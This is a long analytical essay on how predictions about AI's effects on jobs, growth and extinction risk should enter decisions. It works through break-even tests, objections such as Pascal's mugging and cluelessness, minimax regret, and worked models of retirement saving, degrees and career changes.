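Today's figures should therefore change someone's mind more about some predictions than about others. Suppose a person thinks three accounts are equally likely: AI is already displacing workers steadily, AI will displace them suddenly in the 2030s, or AI will never displace them on a large scale. The chance of seeing figures as normal as today's is perhaps 20 percent if the first account is true, and perhaps 90 percent if either of the others is. After seeing the figures, the person should give steady displacement a 10 percent chance and each of the others 45 percent. The figures are strong evidence against steady displacement, but sudden displacement is still as likely as no large-scale displacement.

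Employment totals can't be used to tell those two apart until it is too late to prepare. Earlier signs would include companies handing whole research projects to AI, a drop in junior hiring that spreads well beyond software and customer service, and exposed industries producing much more with fewer people.

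## Arguments over whether such predictions should enter decisions

People who wait for official statistics to show that AI is displacing workers may have no time left to prepare, but preparing now may waste money if the displacement never comes. A forecast can help them choose only if it is *decision-relevant*, meaning that it would change which available option is best. Someone who would keep the same job, house and savings whatever happens with AI has no practical use for even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive.

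### The break-even test

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not an event happens, and gains B if it does. If the event has probability p, the precaution gains p × B on average, so it is worth taking when

p × B > C, or p > C/B.

The ratio C/B is the *break-even probability*, above which a precaution is worth taking. It is 5 percent for a precaution that costs 1 and gains 20 if the event happens, and 83 percent for one that costs 10 and gains 12. Someone who gives the event a 10 percent chance and someone who gives it a 70 percent chance should therefore both take the first precaution and refuse the second, despite their disagreement about the future.

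The test's inputs are easy to get wrong. B is the difference the precaution makes, which may be much smaller than the damage the event does. If the cheap precaution works only half the time, its average gain falls to 10 and its break-even probability doubles to 10 percent. C should be lower if the precaution is useful even without the event, as a new skill often is. p is the chance that the event happens while the precaution still works, so a forecast for 2050 is of little use in judging a precaution that wears out in five years.

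C and B should also measure what matters to the person, not just dollars, because a dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost an income. If each dollar counts three times as much after the loss, the gain from the expensive precaution rises from 12 to 36, and its break-even probability falls from 83 to 28 percent. This is why people sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

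### The case for giving the predictions weight

The predictions concern nearly everything people plan for, including their income, their children's prospects and possibly their survival. With so much at stake, even a small chance that the predictions are right can justify a modest sacrifice.

The probabilities aren't especially small either. Most American homeowners insure against fire, though only about one home in 400 has one in a given year. The economists who gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance considered it much more likely than that, although rapid progress wouldn't necessarily hurt any particular household.

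Some preparations also take more time than a warning is likely to give. If a country needs eight years to build power lines or train specialists, and the first clear sign comes two years before the event, a country that waits for the sign won't be ready in time. It has to decide earlier, using the probability estimate available today, however rough.

When preparation can wait, a forecast too weak to justify full preparation can still justify paying to keep options open. Suppose preparing costs $10 and returns $20 if the event happens, which has a 30 percent chance. Preparing now loses $4 on average (0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4). But suppose someone can pay $1 to keep the ability to prepare later, once a reliable sign shows whether the event is coming. They then spend the $10 only if it is coming, and gain $2 on average (0.3 × (20 − 10) − 1 = 2). The option is worth less if the sign is less reliable.

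### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All of this depends on a value for p, and some critics doubt that anyone has one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

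That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at most a hundredth of that.

Good track records don't help much in choosing between these predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives an event less than a 1 percent chance, even when the true chance is one in a million. They calculate that detecting this fault would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could reasonably accept, and that a guess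 doesn't meet this standard.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues generally for putting numbers on events that happen only once. A space agency would plan differently for a 5 percent chance of reaching Mars than for a 25 percent chance, but the word "unlikely" covers both. He also points out that a probability doesn't describe how much someone knows, since the chance of heads is 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. When the best forecasters say 17 percent, such events happen about 17 percent of the time, so people who use their numbers make better decisions.

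Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about forecasting in general. They object that extinction estimates haven't earned the same trust, and Alexander's evidence doesn't answer this objection because it comes from questions such as whether a president will be impeached. His claim that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent is also weak. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a person who knows only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf. The chance that the cover is red seems to be a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours.

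A better reply is that nobody can avoid making such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event. They add that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters to those of the AI experts. But when the tournament's questions about AI progress were settled, the superforecasters had done worse than the experts.

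Their objection still allows for acting on most predictions about jobs and growth. They think people can usefully forecast AI's abilities and economic effects, and that preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting AI does.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately instead of combining it with everything else in one number. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides don't. Lohn calls the lower figure *belief* and the upper one *plausibility*. Someone who guesses that the hidden sides are like the visible ones would say 1/3, but that number alone doesn't show how much is unknown.

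An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent could likewise mean very different things. They might think they know everything relevant and that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Or they might know almost nothing, with 0.1 percent of the relevant evidence pointing towards catastrophe, 0.3 percent pointing away and 99.6 percent unknown. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

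A range can be enough to make a decision. Since the chance of a star is between 17 and 67 percent, a bet on a star is worth taking if it breaks even at 5 percent and not worth taking if it breaks even at 83 percent, whatever the hidden sides show. The hidden sides matter only if the break-even probability is inside the range, such as 40 percent. (Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always limits on the true probability, particularly when experts contradict one another, but for the die they are.) Similarly, a precaution against extinction that breaks even at 0.1 percent is worth taking on either median from the tournament, while one that breaks even at 1 percent is worth taking only on the experts' median.

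### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also lead to absurd results. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

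Work on preventing human extinction can seem to rest on the same reasoning. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger makes his case without magic, using plausible facts about how long humanity might last and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect its future.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues against refusing all such bets. He defends the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a certain modest good if the prize is large enough. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria or on research with a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but argues that the alternatives to his view are worse.

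In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the paradox with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 0.999 probability of working. He then offers more swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and it doesn't work.

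To avoid this ending, a person must refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. Refusing a swap is easiest to justify if there is a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. With a ceiling, though, the value of more happiness depends on how much there has already been, so the better choice of charity today might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position, in which people may reasonably accept or refuse such bets.

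Few decisions about AI depend on solving this paradox. A 3 percent chance is 300 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Any one person's chance of changing the outcome may still be very small, but the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this with voting, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election and people don't usually think that voters have been tricked.

One useful check is to count only people alive today. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death, so the programme would be a bargain even without counting future generations. If the case for it works only when trillions of people who might live in distant galaxies are included, it is much closer to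 Pascal's mugging. The calculation's weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure, and the programme might even increase the risk.

### Not knowing which way is better

The philosopher James Lenman turned that last worry into a general argument, which MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lays out. Many actions affect which people are born, and those people's actions have effects for centuries. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, nobody can tell which acts are right, and nobody can even be sure that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Lenman concludes that this theory of right action must be false.

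Greaves thinks much of the problem disappears once people judge acts by their expected consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a dictator. But not helping her might just as easily lead to a dictator. Because there is no reason to think either possibility is more likely, they cancel out, and only the foreseeable benefit of helping her remains. *Clues for Consequentialists* adds the statistical reply that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

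Greaves thinks the problem is harder when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no such symmetry. Bednets save children from malaria, which also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this change does further good and that it does harm, and no agreed way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

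Attempts to steer AI look like her hard cases. Slowing it down might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. The field's history is not reassuring, since some of the people who feared careless development of AGI founded companies that are now racing to build it.

One response Greaves considers is to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose a policy to slow AI is worth +10 if it makes the world safer and −10 if it makes it more dangerous, and the evidence is compatible with any chance of success from 40 to 70 percent. The policy's expected value could then be anything from −2 to +4. Under the more permissive of the rules she discusses, it would be acceptable either to adopt the policy or to reject it.

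If the policy also brings a guaranteed benefit worth 3, such as better protection against hackers, its average value is between +1 and +7, so it is worth adopting anywhere in that range. Side benefits that don't depend on the forecast can therefore settle a choice that the forecast leaves open.

Cluelessness is a much weaker objection to preparing for a change than to trying to control it. A family that saves six months' expenses can't know every effect of doing so, but it has good reason to think the savings will help if someone loses a job.

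### Arguments too clever to trust

A person who finds no fault in the case for acting on a prediction may still be right not to act. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose revised history of the ancient world centered on astronomical catastrophes. The books seemed obviously correct to Alexander, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He decided that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in that field and went back to trusting archaeology professors.

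This reasoning about probability is sound. If false arguments convince someone as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and a claim that was 5 percent likely to be true is still 5 percent likely. If true arguments are twice as likely to convince, the probability rises only to about 9.5 percent. A long essay with no visible mistakes should therefore change most readers' minds much less than it seems to. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

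He limits the advice, though, to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and still trusts his own reasoning in most cases. He also thinks it is good that some people take strange ideas seriously, because only they would discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

Where Alexander distrusts his own judgment, he defers to experts, and many experts on AI don't dismiss the predictions. He doesn't either, and puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100 at 20 percent. His advice is most useful for predictions that people can't test by trying out an AI system, such as what owners will do with their profits once machines do most work. It gives good reason not to make an expensive and irreversible choice because of one persuasive essay, but little reason to refuse a cheap precaution.

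### Attention taken from present harms

Preparing for the future uses time and money that could help people now. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that focusing on extinction distracts from harms that are already visible, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence.

The break-even test can account for part of this complaint, because the real cost of a precaution is the good its money would otherwise have done. Suppose the cheap precaution costs 1, but spending that 1 on people whom AI has already harmed would do 3 units of good. The real cost is then 3, and with a gain of 20 the break-even probability rises from 5 to 15 percent, which could easily reverse the decision. If the present-day programme is wasteful, the break-even probability could instead fall below 5 percent.

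Research can test whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms. In experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures. If a legislature has time to pass only one law on AI this year, a bill about superintelligence might well displace one about biased hiring software. Some measures avoid this conflict. For example, requiring companies to report serious AI failures would help the people those failures hurt now and might give early warning of worse ones.

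### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

Predictions about AI may help bring about what they predict, just as a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, it has a reason to hurry and cut corners on safety, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. If many young people abandon an occupation because they expect machines to take it over, employers who can't find staff have more reason to buy the machines.

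The simple test doesn't account for this because it assumes that preparing doesn't change p. Suppose an event would cost 100, and a precaution that costs 1 would reduce the damage to 80. With a 10 percent chance of the event, doing nothing costs 10 on average, and taking the precaution costs 1 + 0.10 × 80 = 9. If the precaution also raises the chance of the event to 12 percent, the average cost of taking it becomes 1 + 0.12 × 80 = 10.6, and doing nothing is better. In this example, a rise of only 1.25 percentage points cancels the benefit.

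But a forecast can prevent what it predicts. People who expect a flood may build a wall, and a warning about unsafe AI makes disaster less likely if it leads developers to test their systems better. Ignoring the forecast doesn't remove the danger, since other governments and companies will still act on it. So the objection applies mainly to actors large enough to change the odds, and to measures that rivals would copy or answer. It applies to a national programme to build AGI first, which might hasten AGI's arrival, but not to one household's savings.

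### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people can't agree on a probability, or even on a useful range. They can still compare options by *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best available one would have done. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the standard definition. If w(c, s) is how well option c does in situation s, then

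regret of c in s = (the highest w that any option achieves in s) − w(c, s).

The *minimax regret* rule is to find each option's largest regret across all the situations and pick the option with the smallest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay people in compensation.

Suppose the owner of an office building wonders whether AI will end most office work. The owner can leave the building as it is, convert it to flats now, or refit it so that it can be converted later. The values below are in millions of dollars.

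| Option | Value if office work continues | Value if it mostly ends | Regret if it continues | Regret if it mostly ends | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as offices | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Convert now | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Refit for later conversion | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The refit's largest possible regret is smaller than any other option's, so minimax regret selects it, although it isn't the best option in either situation. A more cautious rule, *maximin*, compares options only by their worst possible values. It selects converting now, which is worth at least 4. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two methods.

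An owner who could estimate the chance that office work mostly ends could choose the option with the highest average value: leaving the building alone if the chance is below 25 percent, the refit if it is between 25 and 50 percent, and converting now if it is above 50 percent. People with different estimates could still agree on the refit if all their estimates fell between 25 and 50 percent.

Climate researchers already use minimax regret on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and economy from published work and used them to produce candidate policies. It then compared how badly each policy could turn out if another model were correct, without estimating how likely each model was to be right. It found that guarding against a mistaken model called for faster cuts in emissions.

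The rule has two serious weaknesses. One is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose the owner could also turn the building into a data centre, worth 0 if office work continues and 12 if it mostly ends. The largest regret for the refit is now 9 (12 − 3), while for the flats it is still 6. The best choice under the rule therefore changes from the refit to the flats, even though the data centre, with a largest regret of 10, is not chosen.

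Minimax regret's other weakness is that someone has to choose which situations to include. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it is even more vulnerable to Pascal's mugger than expected value is. If the list includes a situation in which he keeps his promise, refusing him has an enormous regret, however unlikely that situation is. Leaving that situation out is sensible, but it requires judging it too improbable to consider, so minimax regret reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it.

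A simpler approach is to look for an option that does tolerably in every situation. Philosophers call this *robust satisficing*, and *Tough enough?* by Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examines it as a rule for long-term policy. If the building's owner must earn at least 3 to repay a loan, leaving the offices alone is too risky, but the refit and the flats are both acceptable, and the owner can choose between them on other grounds. The answer depends on the minimum, since a minimum of 4 would also rule out the refit.

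Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This requirement is sensible but not sufficient. A robust policy also has to be acceptable if the risk turns out to be high, and a policy that meets their requirement could still be far too weak in that case.

People can also postpone part of the decision. In an *adaptive plan*, they state in advance what they will watch, what level will make them act, and what they will then do. After the refit, the owner might decide to start converting the building once a fifth of the city's office space has been empty for a year. Setting the level beforehand makes it harder to explain away when it is reached.

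An adaptive plan works only if the sign that triggers it comes early enough. If converting a building takes two years and most tenants leave within one year of the sign, the owner loses a year's rent. Slow preparations for AI must therefore either begin in part now or rely on a sign that comes earlier than changes in employment and growth figures.

The sign can also appear for an unrelated reason. The rise of home working after 2020 emptied a fifth or more of the offices in several American cities before AI had replaced many office workers. The owner of an empty office loses the rent whatever the cause, but the cause would matter a great deal to a government that had promised to compensate people displaced by AI.

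### Which objections survive

None of the six objections justifies ignoring the predictions, but several are good reasons to reject particular responses to them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that disputed estimates are a poor basis for coercion, especially when the break-even probability falls within the range of serious estimates. Greaves's hard cases and the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts are strong objections to large, hard-to-reverse attempts to speed up AI, slow it down or win a race. They are weak objections to preparations meant only to help people cope with whatever happens.

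Pascal's mugging is a problem for arguments that depend on astronomical numbers of future people, but not for forecasts about jobs and incomes in the next few decades. Decisions based on predictions should also take into account the needs of people whom AI is already harming, which will sometimes be great enough to settle the matter. Alexander's distrust of clever arguments is a reason to demand much more evidence before taking an expensive, irreversible step than before taking a cheap, reversible one.

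## Saving, education and careers

In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because it wouldn't matter. According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He thought everyone would then have enough income to buy whatever they wanted, so living standards wouldn't depend on wages or savings.

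Musk did attach a condition, which HousingWire quotes: "If any of the things that we said are true". The word "any" makes the condition much too easy to meet. AI could surpass all human intelligence by 2030, as he predicts, and people would still need savings if the owners of the machines kept the gains.

### The replies

Financial professionals mostly rejected Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, called it poor advice and a major risk for most people. A writer for Fox News called it "reckless advice" for ordinary Americans. People who sell investments benefit when other people save, so by itself their disapproval is weak evidence that the advice is bad.

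The economist Allison Schrager gave a fuller answer in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. She went through four possible futures:

- AI resembles railways or electricity. Share prices rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save.
- AI is far more powerful than that and, for example, cures cancer. People then live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for, and human carers probably become more expensive.
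- AI disappoints and the data centres don't pay off. Share prices fall and stay low for years, and the government has less money for pensions.
- AI kills everyone. Saving is then pointless, but she doesn't think this possibility should dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

Schrager barely considers the future Musk predicts, except to doubt that a robot nurse could replace human company. She also leaves out mass job loss, which would have strengthened her case, because people who can no longer earn a wage need savings most. Varghese (2026) comes closer to this point in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, arguing that cheaper services can help but that changes in a person's pay and largest bills matter more. For example, free legal advice does little for a retired tenant who can't pay the rent.

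People who expect transformative AI soon disagree about saving. In online discussions, some say they save less and give the money away or spend it. Others say they save more because they expect wealth to be especially valuable when AI takes off, or buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and the first two people to reply argued against stopping. One wrote that anyone who foresees a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. The other pointed out that a person who sees an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

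David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies global catastrophes, has proposed a compromise in which people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of it arriving by then would save 60 percent of the normal amount. Denkenberger meant this as a rough guide. His early calculations suggested saving somewhat more, and he made exceptions for people whose employers add generously to their savings and for people who expect to lose their jobs to machines soon.

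*A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, puts the chance of AI ending humanity at over 50 percent and has stopped paying into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) says he hasn't added a dollar in ten years. It is too early to say that his forecast was wrong, but American share prices more than tripled over that decade, so acting on it has already cost him large investment gains.

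### A model of how much to save

A simple model can show when these choices make sense. A person earns 1 during working life, saves a share *s* of it without interest, and spends the savings in old age. Spending an amount *c* gives satisfaction ln(c), the natural logarithm of *c*. Every doubling of spending therefore adds the same satisfaction, and an extra dollar adds more when spending is low. With probability *p*, savings turn out not to matter, either because everyone is dead or because everything is free.

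If the person has no other income in old age, the best *s* is the one that maximises

ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln(s).

The first part is satisfaction during working life. The second is satisfaction in old age, which counts only if savings still matter. At the best *s*, saving a little more would cost as much satisfaction now as it would add later on average. In symbols, 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s, which gives

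s = (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p).

With *p* at zero, the person should save 50 percent. With *p* at 0.5, the answer is 33 percent, while Denkenberger's rule gives 25 percent. Even at a 90 percent chance that savings become irrelevant, the person should still save 9 percent. The rule cuts too deeply here because, as savings shrink, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable in the cases where the person needs it. (Interest wouldn't change these answers. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also means that a smaller amount is enough, and with this measure of satisfaction the two effects cancel.)

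Most people expect some later income from work or a pension, and AI might take it away. Suppose this income is 0.5, and *q* is the chance that the person loses it while savings still matter. The best *s* now maximises

ln(1 − s) + (1 − p − q) ln(0.5 + s) + q ln(s).

The table compares the results with Denkenberger's rule, leaving out his exceptions and treating *p* + *q* as the chance of transformative AI.

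| Chance that savings become irrelevant (p) | Chance of losing later income (q) | Best share to save | Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 0 | 17% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |

Someone who gives transformative AI a 40 percent chance, split evenly between futures where savings are useless and futures where savings are all they have, should save 30 percent. The risk of displacement raises their savings rate above the 25 percent they would choose if they had never heard of AI, whereas the rule would lower it to 15 percent.

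In this model the two risks cancel when *q*, the chance of losing the later income, is half of *p*, the chance that savings will be useless. A person who saves 25 percent has 0.75 to spend in old age if the later income continues, but only 0.25 if it is lost. An extra dollar is worth three times as much in the second case, so a small chance of losing the income can outweigh a larger chance that the dollar will be useless.

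Soares's choice can be right for someone with his beliefs. At a 50 percent chance of extinction, a person who is sure of a later income should save nothing. A 10 percent chance of losing that income raises the best saving rate from zero to 17 percent. The rate also rises to 17 percent if the later income is certain but an employer matches savings dollar for dollar, although employers usually match only the first few percent of pay.

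The reversal depends on how badly off people would be without their later income. The model assumes they would have only their savings, which is too harsh for a country with public pensions. With both risks at 20 percent, the best share falls back to 25 percent if people can count on keeping a quarter of the lost income, and further if they can keep more. Tiarsmith puts the average American retiree's Social Security cheque at $2,095 a month, which would help but not provide a comfortable living. It would also be less secure than usual in this situation, because taxes on wages pay for most of it.

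Choosing values for *p* and *q* is harder than solving the equation. If AGI were the only way for savings to become irrelevant, *p* for someone retiring in 2050 would be lower than the expert panel's 40 percent chance of AGI by then, because savings would still matter in some futures with AGI.

Workers' fears of losing a job to AI don't translate directly into *q* either, because most people who lose a job find another. The fears also vary widely. Hartley and colleagues found that 53 percent of workers who don't use AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it within two years below 5 percent, while a tenth of those who use it put the chance above 50 percent. Workers with such different expectations should probably make different plans.

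### Why worried workers expect to save less

Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that workers who fear AI expect to save less. Economists predict that people who fear losing their income will save more while they still have it, which they call *precautionary saving*.

Both studies use surveys of about 1,300 American household heads, carried out in December 2024 and December 2025. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) found that the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent. In the second survey, 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry.

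Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, found that the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent. Workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect this, after adjusting for income, age and many other differences.

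The surveys suggest that this is not because people share Musk's view. The worried workers feared losing their jobs, which they would have little reason to fear if they expected to have everything they wanted. Workers who thought AI would make them more productive were less likely to expect a fall in their saving. *Shaping the Future of Work* (Bracha and Tang, 2025), an earlier study of the 2024 survey, found that about 21 percent of respondents expected AI to make their finances worse within one to five years.

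Shortage of money is a better explanation than AI worries for why some workers expected to save less. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11 percent of the rest. When Chapleau and colleagues took this into account, the link between AI worries and saving became weaker and less certain. Workers with both money problems and AI worries were the most likely to expect to save less.

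The timing of the income loss also matters. In the model, savers lose income in old age, after a working life in which to prepare. A worker who expects to lose a job next spring may already be planning to live on precautionary savings, which are meant for such a loss.

The result also has technical weaknesses. The study defines saving as income that people neither spend *nor invest*, so a worker who moved money from a savings account into shares might count as saving less. About a tenth of workers in the 2025 survey, at most about 130 people, were worried. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey*, a summary of both studies, presents the fears as a cause of the change in saving plans, but a correlation in two surveys can't establish that.

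### Starting a degree and finishing one

Joshua Clymer took a gap year in 2022, with two years left of his mathematics and computer science studies at Columbia University. By the following spring he didn't expect to return. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said there was a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within twenty years. He had started work at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could. A colleague there had left Stanford for similar reasons.

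Two more years of study can still be worth the money for a student who is confident that AI will wipe out the benefit within twenty years. Suppose each year at university costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay, and a degree then raises pay by $20,000 a year for forty years. Suppose also that every year, starting now, there is the same chance that AI permanently wipes out this advantage. The table shows what a student should expect if they are 90 percent sure the advantage will be gone within twenty years.

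| | Two years left | Four years left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the degree from here | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Average gain in pay | $129,000 | $102,000 |
| Chance of losing the advantage within ten years that would make the degree a bad buy | above about 75% | above about 50% |

The same belief supports finishing a half-completed degree but not starting one from scratch. A new student pays twice as much and waits twice as long for the first higher pay cheque, by which time the salary advantage is more likely to have disappeared. The figures are invented and count only money, and the result would differ for a cheap public university or an expensive medical school. Clymer mainly wanted to prevent a disaster, and if he was right about the danger, two extra years spent working to prevent it could be worth far more than a higher salary.

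His warning to a former classmate, "You're not going to have a computer science job", has turned out partly right. The Stanford payroll study found a serious fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but most of those jobs still existed in 2025, and the classmate would have graduated by then.

Marken and Ash (2026), in *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI*, found that most employers still prefer candidates with a degree and that nearly half expect AI to make degrees more important within five years. Employers have no special ability to forecast AI, but their preferences determine whether a degree pays off, at least for the next few years. A student with two years left has to earn back much of the degree's cost in that period.

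Most students who worry about AI seem to be changing direction instead of dropping out. Almost a third of college students were changing their career plans because of AI, according to an August 2026 CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll discussed in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026). *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs data on enrolment shifting between subjects. AI isn't the only reason for such shifts. *Passion vs. paycheck* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that loan costs and a weaker job market are also pushing families to think about salary and stability.

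Changing subject in the first year sets a student back little, so a modest probability of displacement can justify it, but it is hard to know which subject to choose. For years, parents and politicians told young people to learn to code because it was the safe choice, and programming became one of the first professions whose work AI could do well. A student who switches to whatever looks safe this year is forecasting the future of particular occupations, which is harder than forecasting that AI will improve. A student who keeps some choice open, for example by taking courses that count towards two subjects, depends less on getting that forecast right.

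Parents face a similar question earlier, when they decide whether to save for college. Anton Korinek, the economist whose wage models appeared above, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they weren't saving for their children's college education. The children were eight and six, and the Korineks expected AI to be smarter than most humans by the time the children grew up. The older child will reach college age in about 2033.

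If the Korineks are right, they have avoided saving for something their children won't use. American families who save for college in 529 plans can withdraw the money for other purposes, paying income tax and a 10 percent penalty on the growth only. If $10,000 has grown to $16,000, the penalty is $600. A family that saves nothing and then needs to pay for college must cover the whole cost from income or loans. By the break-even test, a cautious family should therefore open an account even if it thinks college will probably be obsolete, unless it has a much better use for the money now.

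### Changing career

Workers deciding whether to leave an occupation need to know how quickly employers will act once they realise machines could do the work. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this with German tax advisers, most of whom run small firms. Their final sample was 1,736 people surveyed between November 2024 and April 2025.

The economists first asked the tax advisers what share of the main tasks in four occupations a machine could already do. They then showed a randomly chosen three-quarters of the advisers estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency. The institute put the share at 100 percent for tax clerks, who do bookkeeping and payroll, and at 62 percent for tax advisers. Almost all the advisers had guessed too low, with 99.3 percent underestimating the share for clerks.

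The advisers changed their minds about the technology. Those who saw the estimates for all four occupations raised their own figure for clerks by 13 percentage points on average, and for advisers by 9. But their plans for hiring and dismissing staff over the next three years didn't detectably change. Other plans and expectations did:

| Outcome | Typical answer without the information | Effect of the new beliefs |
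|---|---|---|
| Expected change in profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected change in wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
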